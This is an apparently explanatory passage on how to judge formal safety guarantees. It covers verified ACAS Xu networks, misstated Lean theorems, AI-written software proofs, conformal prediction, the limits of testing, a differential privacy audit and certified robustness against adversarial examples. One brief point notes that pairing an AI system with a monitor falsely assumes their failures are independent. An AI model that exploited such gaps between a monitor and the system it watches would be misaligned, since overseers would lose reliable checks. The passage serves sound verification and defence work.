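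Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the whole loop by working backward from collisions.

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into small cells, and round the networks' inputs to match, so that there are finitely many cases.
2. Start from the cells in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally when they lose vertical separation.
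3. Go back one second and find every cell from which the networks' own command leads into one of those cells. Repeat.
4. If no cells remain, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, use smaller cells and search again, then replay any surviving encounter without rounding.

The replays produced collisions in the original, unrounded system. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, instant responses to commands, ideal turns and an intruder that only flies straight. Such generous assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but here they strengthen the finding of danger because neither sensor errors nor an erratic intruder could have caused the collisions.

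In one encounter, a faster aircraft approaches the drone from behind. The table shows part of it.

| Time until vertical separation is lost | Command | Distance | Where the intruder is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds | Weak right | 4,208 feet | Behind, 3° to the left |
| 12 seconds | Weak right | 3,367 feet | Behind, 14° to the right |
| 7 seconds | Strong right | 2,306 feet | Behind, 32° to the right |
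| 5 seconds | Strong right | 1,787 feet | Behind, 39° to the right |

The positions imply that the drone flies at about 960 feet per second and the intruder at about 1,200. The intruder is crossing behind the drone from left to right. If the drone had flown straight from the first row onward, the two would never have come within 2,800 feet of each other. The right turn takes the drone into the intruder's path, and if the last command continues, they are just under 500 feet apart when they lose vertical separation.

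Four different networks gave the commands during these eleven seconds, so a property of any one of them could not describe the whole sequence. The finding applies to a compressed version of an early prototype, so it does not show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. Developers of verification tools have kept using the single-network properties as a benchmark, but success on it does not show whether the system avoids collisions.

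Ordinary software has the same problem. Lean is a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and lean-zip is a file compressor written in it, with proofs of its compression and decompression. The blog kirancodes.me describes a test of lean-zip on malformed files. A 156-byte archive whose header gave its size as several exabytes crashed the program, because the unverified code that reads headers tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure. The test also found a bug in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proved parts withstood the test, which is good evidence for the proofs, but a user would still have seen a "verified" program crash.

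Announcements can make it unclear how much of a system has been verified. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project that had formally verified all the core "chips" of SP1 Hypercube, software that produces short proofs that another program ran correctly. The chips are components that check particular kinds of processor instruction. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) discusses a bug found after the announcement and explains that the verification established strong properties for certain parts of the system. Readers could easily take "all of the core chips" to mean the whole product rather than those parts.

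### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

AI systems now write machine-checked proofs quickly and in large numbers. The kernel catches mistakes in a proof, but it can't check whether the theorem says what its author meant. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells help with this work, but the published record supports their argument.

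In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counted 290 theorems with such code and found that in around 38 cases, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, so the file does not confirm the proof of the conjecture. As the post notes, OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it verified every main theorem. The presence of Lean code therefore does not show that a paper's main theorem has been checked.

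A formal statement can look right but differ subtly from the intended claim. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena Project shows a two-line Lean version that leaves out "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

The developer would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a purchasing agent never overspends, and writes the property as "budget − spent ≥ 0". In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 50 − 80 equals 0. The property is therefore true of every agent, including one that spends 80 from a budget of 50. The correct version is "spent ≤ budget".

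Long statements are harder to inspect. The company Axiom published a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The statement alone needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena Project, whose author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave out a real group and make the theorem false. The same argument does not work for safety properties, because a mistake in one can just as easily make the proof trivial.

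AI systems can also write the specifications. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a benchmark that asks for both specifications and proved programs. They judged its specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, but the benchmark's formal comparison accepted only 81.3%. That comparison can reject a valid specification written in an unusual way, so the true error rate probably lies between 1.2% and 18.7%. Even a 1.2% error rate would matter to someone relying on thousands of specifications that nobody had read.

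Human experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) reported a wrong rounding constant in the formal specification of libcrux, Cryspen's verified cryptography library. The error was in the definition of correct behavior for one step of ML-KEM, a standard method for exchanging secret keys. Symbolic Software and Cryspen were in a public dispute, and this is one side's account, but anyone can compare the constant with the published standard.

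The proof checker can also fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in which Lean's ordinary evaluator and its faster native evaluator gave different answers about whether a piece of text was empty. Together, the two answers produced a contradiction, which could be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean team fixed the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days. Such errors are rarer than misstated theorems. They are also easier to guard against, because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses and a second checker can examine the same proof.

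Anthropic took both precautions with its own AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel accepted it. The company also compared the theorem's statement with the one already in Lean's main mathematics library. Independent checking was still difficult, because the proof has 13 million lines. The Xena Project post reports that attempts to compile it ran out of memory until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

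### What the 2026 software proofs cover

Anthropic published the largest set of such proofs about everyday software on October 22, 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to try to make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes the input to the library.

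Claude turned the tests into theorems covering 239 entry points in 123 libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude proved that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

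Theorems go far beyond tests, because no amount of testing could cover the roughly 10²⁴¹ different inputs of just 100 bytes. Trying to prove the theorems also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the number of these bugs in the hundreds. One of them, CVE-2026-56132, was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote fixes.

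A proof about a repaired library does not apply to copies installed before the fixes. Anthropic published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for those it could not prove and the new components that readers have to trust.

The theorems also assume a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux, running each program as a single thread with all its libraries built in. The proofs don't cover hardware faults. Anthropic acknowledged that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and load the standard C library, glibc, when the program starts. Few users therefore run the exact program that a theorem covers.

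This gap weakens the evidence, but the evidence is still useful. A buffer overflow usually comes from the source code, so it would often appear on both kinds of processor, and a proof that excludes it on one is good evidence that it is absent on the other. It is not a guarantee, because a single relevant difference between the processors could be enough for an attacker.

Researchers have begun to close the gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete run of an x86 program with glibc built in. Such proofs are difficult. One short glibc routine for comparing text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the chosen processor, while the simpler RISC-V library does the same job with 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

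Leip publishes the assumptions too. The processor must match the one in the developers' test machine, requests to the operating system for memory must succeed, and nothing outside may interfere with the program. The theorem still holds if the program crashes during startup. A reader can check most of these conditions, so the announcement is more useful than one that only calls the program "verified".

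None of the no-crash proofs shows that a program does what it is supposed to do, and a better model of the machine would not change that. A program that reads its input and immediately exits meets the no-crash condition. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a payment library could send money to the wrong account without crashing.

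Some of the October results do address correct behavior. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which compresses data, meets its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. To check that description against standard Python, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases. Developers of other formal models should run the same kind of comparison, since it tests the proof's assumption that the model matches the real system.

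### Compare the theorem with the installed system

A reviewer can look for all of these gaps with a short list of comparisons. For example, a company might use one of the 123 libraries in a web server with x86 processors and want to call the server "provably safe from crashes".

1. **Read the formal statement.** Translate it into ordinary words and compare it with the advertised claim, as with L1 control. Then break the system on purpose and see whether the statement still holds. If an agent that overspends passes the budget property, the property is too weak. For the server, the theorem covers one entry point in the library, and the server may call functions that the entry point never reaches.
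2. **Compare the constants.** For each number in the theorem, find the line of code or the setting that fixes it. SafeOpt's β fails here if the code contains a 2 where the proof has a formula. The server needs a limit that rejects inputs of 64 MB or more.
3. **Compare the versions.** The installed file should be identical, byte for byte, to the one in the proof. For a neural network, this includes the weights, the precision of the arithmetic and any processing of the inputs. The server fails this test because its x86 file cannot be the RISC-V file, so the company has evidence about its library and no guarantee.
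4. **Compare the interfaces.** Find out what supplies each input to the proved part and what acts on each output, including units, ranges and delays. ACAS Xu's networks receive sensor readings, and an aircraft that takes time to turn carries out their commands. The server may run the library in many threads at once, which the theorem excludes.
5. **List everything that people must trust without proof.** The table below gives the usual entries.

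| Trusted part | How it can fail | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement and its definitions | It proves a corollary or a property that is always true | Ask an expert who did not write it to read it, and test it on broken systems |
| Axioms and unfinished steps | The proof assumes something false | List the axioms and search for placeholders |
| The proof checker | A bug lets it accept a false proof | Run a second, independent checker |
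| The model of the machine or environment | The real one behaves differently | Run both on the same inputs and count the disagreements |
| The compiler | It introduces a bug after the proof | Ask for a proof about the compiled program |
| Unproved code around the proved part | It crashes or passes on bad data | Fuzz it, as kirancodes.me did with lean-zip |
| Computer arithmetic | Rounding breaks a proof about exact numbers, as it has in some neural-network verifiers | Ask whether the proof includes rounding |
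| Sensors, actuators and hardware | They report or do something the model excludes | Measure their errors and compare them with the margin |

Every proof about a real machine depends on some trusted parts, so a long list of them does not discredit a guarantee. As Leip points out, a proof about compiled code removes the compiler from the list. The checker and the machine model need scrutiny only once for many programs, but the theorem statement needs it for each program.

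## Check what a stated probability covers, and test it by experiment

Many guarantees for learning systems include a probability, because the proof has to allow for data and events that the designer did not choose. As in the thermostat example, the meaning depends on what the probability is taken over, which can be something other than rooms or days. Suppose a company says that its delivery robot is "safe with probability 99%".

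| What the probability ranges over | What the claim still permits |
|---|---|
| The data used for training or calibration | One such robot in a hundred is unsafe on every delivery |
| The street where the robot works | The robot fails every time on one street in a hundred |
| One step | At least one failure in 63% of deliveries, if each has 100 independent steps |
| One delivery | A failure in one delivery in a hundred |
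| The robot's own random choices, on the worst street | A failure in one delivery in a hundred on every street, but no street is worse than that |

A guarantee can combine several of these. For example, SafeOpt's probability is over measurement noise, and its guarantee holds even for the worst function within the assumed norm bound.

### How small risks add up

If each action independently fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of one in a million per action, the chance of at least one failure in a million actions is 63%.

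Butler and Finelli apply this formula to flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program that handles ten inputs per second processes a million in 28 hours. To keep the risk of failure in a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, the program must fail on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

Without evidence of independence, a reviewer should add the risks instead, as with the thermostat's hourly risk of overheating. For the million actions, the sum is 1, which is a useless bound because no probability can exceed 1.

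A tiny risk can also matter across a fleet. Civil aircraft commonly have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still leaves about a 10% chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They consider the limit reasonable because each aircraft has many critical systems.

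### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, turns a predictor's past errors into a bound on its next error. It works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody understands. For example, it can bound the error of a network that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second.

1. **Compute the scores.** Take 19 recorded walks that the network did not train on, and measure how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's real position. In centimeters, the sorted errors are 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 31, 34, 40, 52 and 75.
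2. **Find the quantile.** For 90% coverage, multiply 0.9 by the number of walks plus one, which gives 18, and round up if necessary. The 18th smallest error is 52.
3. **Draw the region.** Put a circle with a radius of 52 centimeters around the next prediction.

If the new walk comes from the same source as the old ones, the circle contains the next pedestrian with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new walk's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds 52 only if it is one of the two largest.

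This argument assumes that the 20 walks are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. It also requires enough data for the chosen coverage. For 99% coverage, step 2 uses the 20th smallest error, but there are only 19, so the circle has to be infinitely large. A finite circle requires at least 99 errors.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over pedestrians. An engineer who happens to record 19 easy walks will draw circles that are too small. With 19 walks, about one calibration set in twelve gives circles that contain fewer than 80% of future pedestrians. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a stronger guarantee that applies to the calibration set an engineer actually has. By their formula, with 250 recorded runs and a 90% target, true coverage is at least 85% for 99 calibration sets in 100.

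### From a prediction to a safe route

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses such circles to plan a robot's route. The planner keeps the robot outside the circles around the predicted positions, and makes new predictions and replans at every step.

To cover a whole run, the method divides the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. A 5% risk over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, so with 2,000 calibration runs the radius of each circle is the 1,996th smallest error. The steps need not be independent, because the proof adds their risks. In a simulation with three pedestrians, all the circles predicted at the start of a run contained their pedestrians in 498 of 500 runs. That rate of 99.6% is well above the guaranteed 95%, as expected when a method adds the risks of failures that tend to occur together.

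Lindemann and colleagues also simulated a car at a busy intersection, and it came too close to a pedestrian in one run out of 100. They say this confirms the theorem, which they interpret as allowing violations in at most 5 of 100 runs. But a car with exactly a 5% risk of violation would have more than 5 violations in 38% of 100-run tests. One violation in 100 runs shows only that the violation rate is below 4.7%, at 95% confidence.

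The simulated car's setup also differed from the theorem's. Its runs lasted 60 steps, but the calculation divided the risk by 30 because calibration data were scarce. The planner used the smallest of several computed radii, and it could violate the distance rule when it found no other solution. The test is therefore evidence about that car and provides little evidence about the theorem.

### Average coverage can hide a dangerous situation

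Suppose 90% of a robot's encounters with pedestrians happen by day and 10% at night. If its circles contain 99% of pedestrians by day and only 9% at night, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds, even though it gives almost no protection to a person who walks only at night.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish this average coverage from coverage for a given individual. No method can guarantee exact coverage in every situation without assumptions about the distribution. Any method that tries must produce trivial regions when situations vary continuously, as walking speed does (*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control*, 2025). An exact speed hardly ever occurs twice, so there are no calibration data for it.

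Engineers can still calibrate separately for a few broad groups, such as day and night. Each group then needs its own data, with at least 99 walks for 99% coverage. A reviewer should ask which groups the developers chose and what the coverage was in the worst one.

### When the robot changes what it predicts

The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that the robot's movements do not change how pedestrians behave. They thought this was roughly true for a cautious car. But changing the size of the circles changes how the robot drives, and people respond to its driving, so walks recorded around the old controller are not exchangeable with walks around the new one.

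Binny and Dixit measured the effect with simulated vehicles that avoid one another. With three vehicles and a single calibration, the circles missed 40.4% of positions, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, the circles missed only 0.3%, against a target of 15%, and the vehicle became so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. So a developer can't assume the shift will be in the safe direction.

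They then recalibrated repeatedly, each time with data from the current controller. After four rounds with three vehicles, the miss rate was 11.0%, or 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor each round. They prove that the circles converge if each change in them causes a smaller change in behavior. Without retraining, the circles started changing again in later rounds, so the 11.0% does not describe a stable state.

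A calibrated margin can make a safe robot unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot must keep its position x at or above 0. The learned model is dx/dt = u, but the real robot obeys dx/dt = −(1 + x)·u, so it moves in the opposite direction from the prediction.

Suppose that in every calibration run the robot starts between 0 and 1 and applies u = −1 for one second. It moves away from the boundary, so every run is safe. By the paper's formula, the model's speed error stays below 6.2 in 90% of runs. The new controller treats 6.2 as the largest possible error. At x = 0, it therefore requires a predicted speed of at least 6.2 away from the boundary and sends u = 6.2. The real robot leaves the safe region at that speed, so the model's error is twice the calibrated bound.

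### Repairs for reacting surroundings

An early repair, in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022), keeps adjusting the regions during use. Methods of this kind control the miss rate averaged over time, so misses can still cluster in one run. Weighted methods give more weight to calibration data that resemble the new conditions, but developers have to estimate how much more likely each case has become. Robust methods widen the regions to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the old one, and their guarantee fails if the real shift is larger. *When Environments Shift* (2026) takes a robust approach to planning when, for example, traffic density or visibility changes.

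Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, calculate how much of the shift the robot itself can cause. Suppose that changing the radius by one meter can raise the prediction errors by at most κ meters. If recalibration gives a radius q, the new radius r must satisfy

r ≥ q + κ × (the change in radius).

In a simulation with small drones, the old radius was 8 meters, q was 1.31 meters and κ was 0.6. Ordinary recalibration would have reduced the radius to 1.31 meters at once. The repaired rule reduces it only to 3.82 meters, because shrinking the radius by 4.18 meters could increase the error by as much as 2.51 meters (0.6 × 4.18).

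In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the target coverage was 90%. Coverage under ordinary recalibration fell to near zero in the early rounds, while the repaired rule stayed on target. The drone simulation is weaker evidence for the repair because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so no method had any.

The repair requires a safe radius for the robot to start from and a κ that is a true upper limit on how strongly the others react. Like the norm bound in SafeOpt, κ cannot be determined from data alone. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third, so it does not cover the drones.

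The risks also add up over rounds. Both simulations allowed a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration in each round. Over 20 rounds those chances sum to 100%, so the theorem's guarantee covers each round separately but provides no useful limit on the risk across all 20.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose risk is acceptable, and directly limit how much more likely a new policy can make any action. If the old policy breaks a rule 1% of the time and no action becomes more than three times as likely, the new policy breaks it at most 3% of the time. They use data from the old policy to choose the limit.

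They also warn against estimating the risk of many policies and deploying the least cautious one that looks safe. That choice favors policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low, which invalidates an ordinary conformal guarantee. Their own guarantee is for the average loss and assumes a stationary environment, so it can cover a language model that changes its answers, but not pedestrians who learn over several weeks that a robot always gives way.

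### Testing cannot establish very small risks

If developers cannot prove that a failure rate is very small, they can try to measure it, but the test would take impractically long. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which is about 5% when λ = 3/t. Zero failures in t hours support, at 95% confidence, only a rate below 3/t. To support a rate below one failure per billion hours, a single machine would have to run without failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and 1,000 machines running at once would need about 340 years.

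Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure per ten-hour flight would have to run for 1.14 million years to show one failure, or for 114 years if 10,000 copies ran at once. Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough, because the remaining bugs show up less and less often. Using data from six programs, they estimated that the last bug they needed to fix would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

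Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who begins with no opinion about a program's reliability, and sees it run for t hours without failure, should give it an even chance of running another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. Stronger confidence has to come from evidence other than the test.

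People often propose having three separately written programs vote. If each program fails independently on one input in a million, two fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input per second, the vote fails about once per 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the risk of failure could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Developers who multiply the failure rate of an AI system by that of its monitor also assume independence, and a test long enough to establish it would face the same limit.

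These limits on testing depend on the system. A chatbot may answer billions of questions in a few weeks, so its developers could collect 3 billion trials. They would then need test questions that resemble future ones and a reliable way to recognize every failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly say that fast simulation moves the doubt from the length of the test to the test equipment. They reject any universal numerical limit on what testing can show, and complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

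### An experiment that refuted a privacy guarantee

Testing is much better at refuting a guarantee, as an audit of a private training method showed. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. Take any two datasets that differ in one example. A training method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results,

P(result from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other) + δ.

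The probability covers only the randomness in training. The claim must hold for every possible pair of datasets, so one bad pair is enough to refute it.

The definition also limits how well anyone can guess whether a model was trained on a given example. Apart from the small term δ, the rate of correct "yes" answers can be at most e^ε times the rate of false ones. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used this limit to test Backpropagation Clipping, a training method with published code and a claimed ε of 0.21. At that ε, the ratio can be at most 1.23.

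They tested it as follows.

1. They took MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and made a second dataset by adding one image with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner.
2. They trained 100,000 models on each dataset.
3. For each model, they measured the loss on the added image, which is low when the model gives the image its wrong label with confidence. They guessed "yes" if the loss was below 2.64.

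The auditors answered "yes" correctly for 4,922 models and wrongly for 174, a ratio of 28. Allowing for chance, they were nearly certain that the true rates were above 4,491 and below 274 per 100,000. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those two bounds is 2.79, so the true ε is almost certainly at least 13 times the claimed value.

They had chosen the image and the threshold in trial runs, and discarded those models before the main test so that an image that looked revealing by luck would not bias the result. The main test was far larger than necessary. About 1,000 models, or 8 hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

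The cause was a bug in how the code calculated the noise. The method hides each example by limiting its influence and adding random noise in proportion to that limit. The code divided the limit by the batch size, although an earlier step had already accounted for the batch size. With batches of 4,096 images, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code, but the models are much less accurate with the right amount of noise. The audit showed that the guarantee didn't hold for the software, but it didn't refute the theorem. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other implementations with very similar mistakes.

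If the attack had failed, that would not have confirmed the guarantee, because another image or a cleverer guesser might have succeeded. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that a proof gives an upper bound on ε and an audit gives a lower bound. If the audit's lower bound exceeds the proved value, there is an error somewhere.

Training thousands of large models is too expensive, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) introduced audits that need only one training run. The auditor randomly adds some of a known set of examples to the training data, and a guesser tries to tell which ones were added. The 2025 paper studies the limits of this method. For some algorithms, experiments suggest that the audit's lower bound stays below the true ε no matter how many examples the audit uses. A one-run audit can therefore miss a violation that an audit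 with more runs would find.

Audits that use only inputs and outputs also work poorly on modern private algorithms, which chain many different components. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a "privacy debugger" that uses some knowledge of a software library's internal workings, so that developers can run it while they write the code.

### Match the test to the probability

A reviewer can test other claims in a similar way, but the right test depends on what the probability covers. If the claim is meant to hold even in the worst environment, the reviewer should search for the hardest one and then make fresh runs there, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their image. If the claim is an average over environments, the reviewer has to sample environments in the stated proportions, because a failure in one hand-picked case does not refute it.

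Suppose a company claims that its robot fails in at most 1% of runs, averaged over the streets it serves. A tester makes 300 runs on randomly chosen streets with the controller that customers will receive. Zero failures would support the claim at 95% confidence, and seven or more would refute it. One to six failures would be inconclusive, and the tester would need more runs.

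## Judging certified robustness results

A neural network may label a photograph correctly, then give a different label after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers proposed many training methods to resist these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, but stronger attacks defeated most of these defenses, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

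Certified defenses use a proof to replace the contest between attacks and defenses. For a given input, they compute a certified radius and prove that no smaller change to the input alters the classifier's label. The radius is a margin for changes in the input rather than for errors in a model.

There are two common ways to measure the size of a change. Its L∞ size is the largest change to any single value in the image. Its L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image values run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with at least a stated certified radius.

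### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each neuron can take. Consider a network with one input x, two neurons and a score:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.2)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1

The network outputs "cat" when the score is positive. At x = 0.5 the neurons equal 0.5 and 0.3, so the score is 0.1. Suppose an attacker can change x by up to 0.1.

1. The input lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
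2. h₁ therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and h₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
3. The lowest score combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so the method cannot certify the answer. The score is actually exactly 0.1 throughout this range, because the two neurons rise and fall together. The bound is too low because the calculation combined h₁ from one input with h₂ from another. For a change of up to r, the method gives a lower bound of 0.1 − 2r on the score, so it is sound but loose, certifying a radius of only 0.05. The answer changes only when x falls to 0.1, so the true radius is 0.4, eight times the certified one.

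Better methods bound each neuron with straight-line functions of the input. In the range above, h₁ is x and h₂ is x − 0.2, so x cancels and the score is exactly 0.1. For this network, straight lines certify the full radius of 0.4. In larger networks, they leave a gap between the bounds and the true output of neurons that can be either on or off. A verifier can close a gap by bounding the "on" and "off" cases separately, a procedure called branch and bound. Thirty undecided neurons have over a billion combinations of cases. The verifier can often discard many at once, but it may still run out of time.

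The best tools combine both ideas, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Universities in the United States and Germany developed the winner, α,β-CROWN. Two researchers created the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, however large, into a new, "smoothed" classifier. It makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels all the copies, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Other researchers introduced the method with guarantees that understated its robustness, and Cohen and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee.

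The certified radius comes from asking how quickly an attacker could change the vote. For two labels, the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose the original classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker moves the image by a distance r, measured in L2. The smoothed answer stays the same if "cat" still wins more than half of the copies.
2. The proof uses no fact about the classifier except p, so it must allow for the worst one. That classifier says "dog" at the points that the move makes relatively more common. The farther a point lies in the direction of the move, the more common the move makes it.
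3. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Along any single direction the noise is a bell curve, so a boundary with a share p of the copies behind it lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies.
4. The move brings the image closer to the boundary by r. More than half of the copies stay behind the boundary as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so this is the certified radius.

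With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that knowing p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower limit from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.5, every copy gets the same label, and the user accepts a 0.1% chance of error. Then 1,000 copies give a radius of 1.23, and 100,000 copies give 1.91. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies.

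That 0.1% covers only the random noise for one image, so over 10,000 images it permits an average of ten wrong certificates. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original network instead, perhaps to save computing time, has no guarantee.

### Convert the radius into brightness levels

An L2 radius of 0.5 is hard to judge until a reviewer converts it into changes to an image. A 32-by-32 color image has 3,072 values, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each value by 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. That is 2.3 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

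| Certified radius | Largest change to one value alone | Largest equal change to every value |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 127 levels | 2.3 levels |
| L2, 1.16 | Any change | About 5 levels |
| L∞, 2/255 | 2 levels | 2 levels |
| L∞, 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |

The same L2 radius allows a smaller change to each pixel value when spread evenly over a larger image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, a radius of 0.5 spread this way changes each value by a third of a level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. The certificate would cover a change of one level in about one value out of nine. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images stay recognizable under more noise, so developers can raise σ and certify larger radii. That is a good answer if the developers have done so, which a reviewer can check by converting the certified radius into levels per value.

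### An unchanged answer can be wrong

A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius. Certified accuracy doesn't reward this, because it counts only correct labels. Once the classifier is in use, however, the correct label is unknown. The user sees only an answer and a radius, and the radius doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is correct. They also note that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover geometric changes. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, although a person would hardly notice.

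Defenders of the field accept that small pixel changes are only part of the problem. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) calls resistance to them a minimal requirement for using a model in security-critical work and adds that a proof ends the cycle of new attacks and defenses. Both points are right, but a proof ends the cycle only for the kind of change it covers, and an attacker can switch to another kind.

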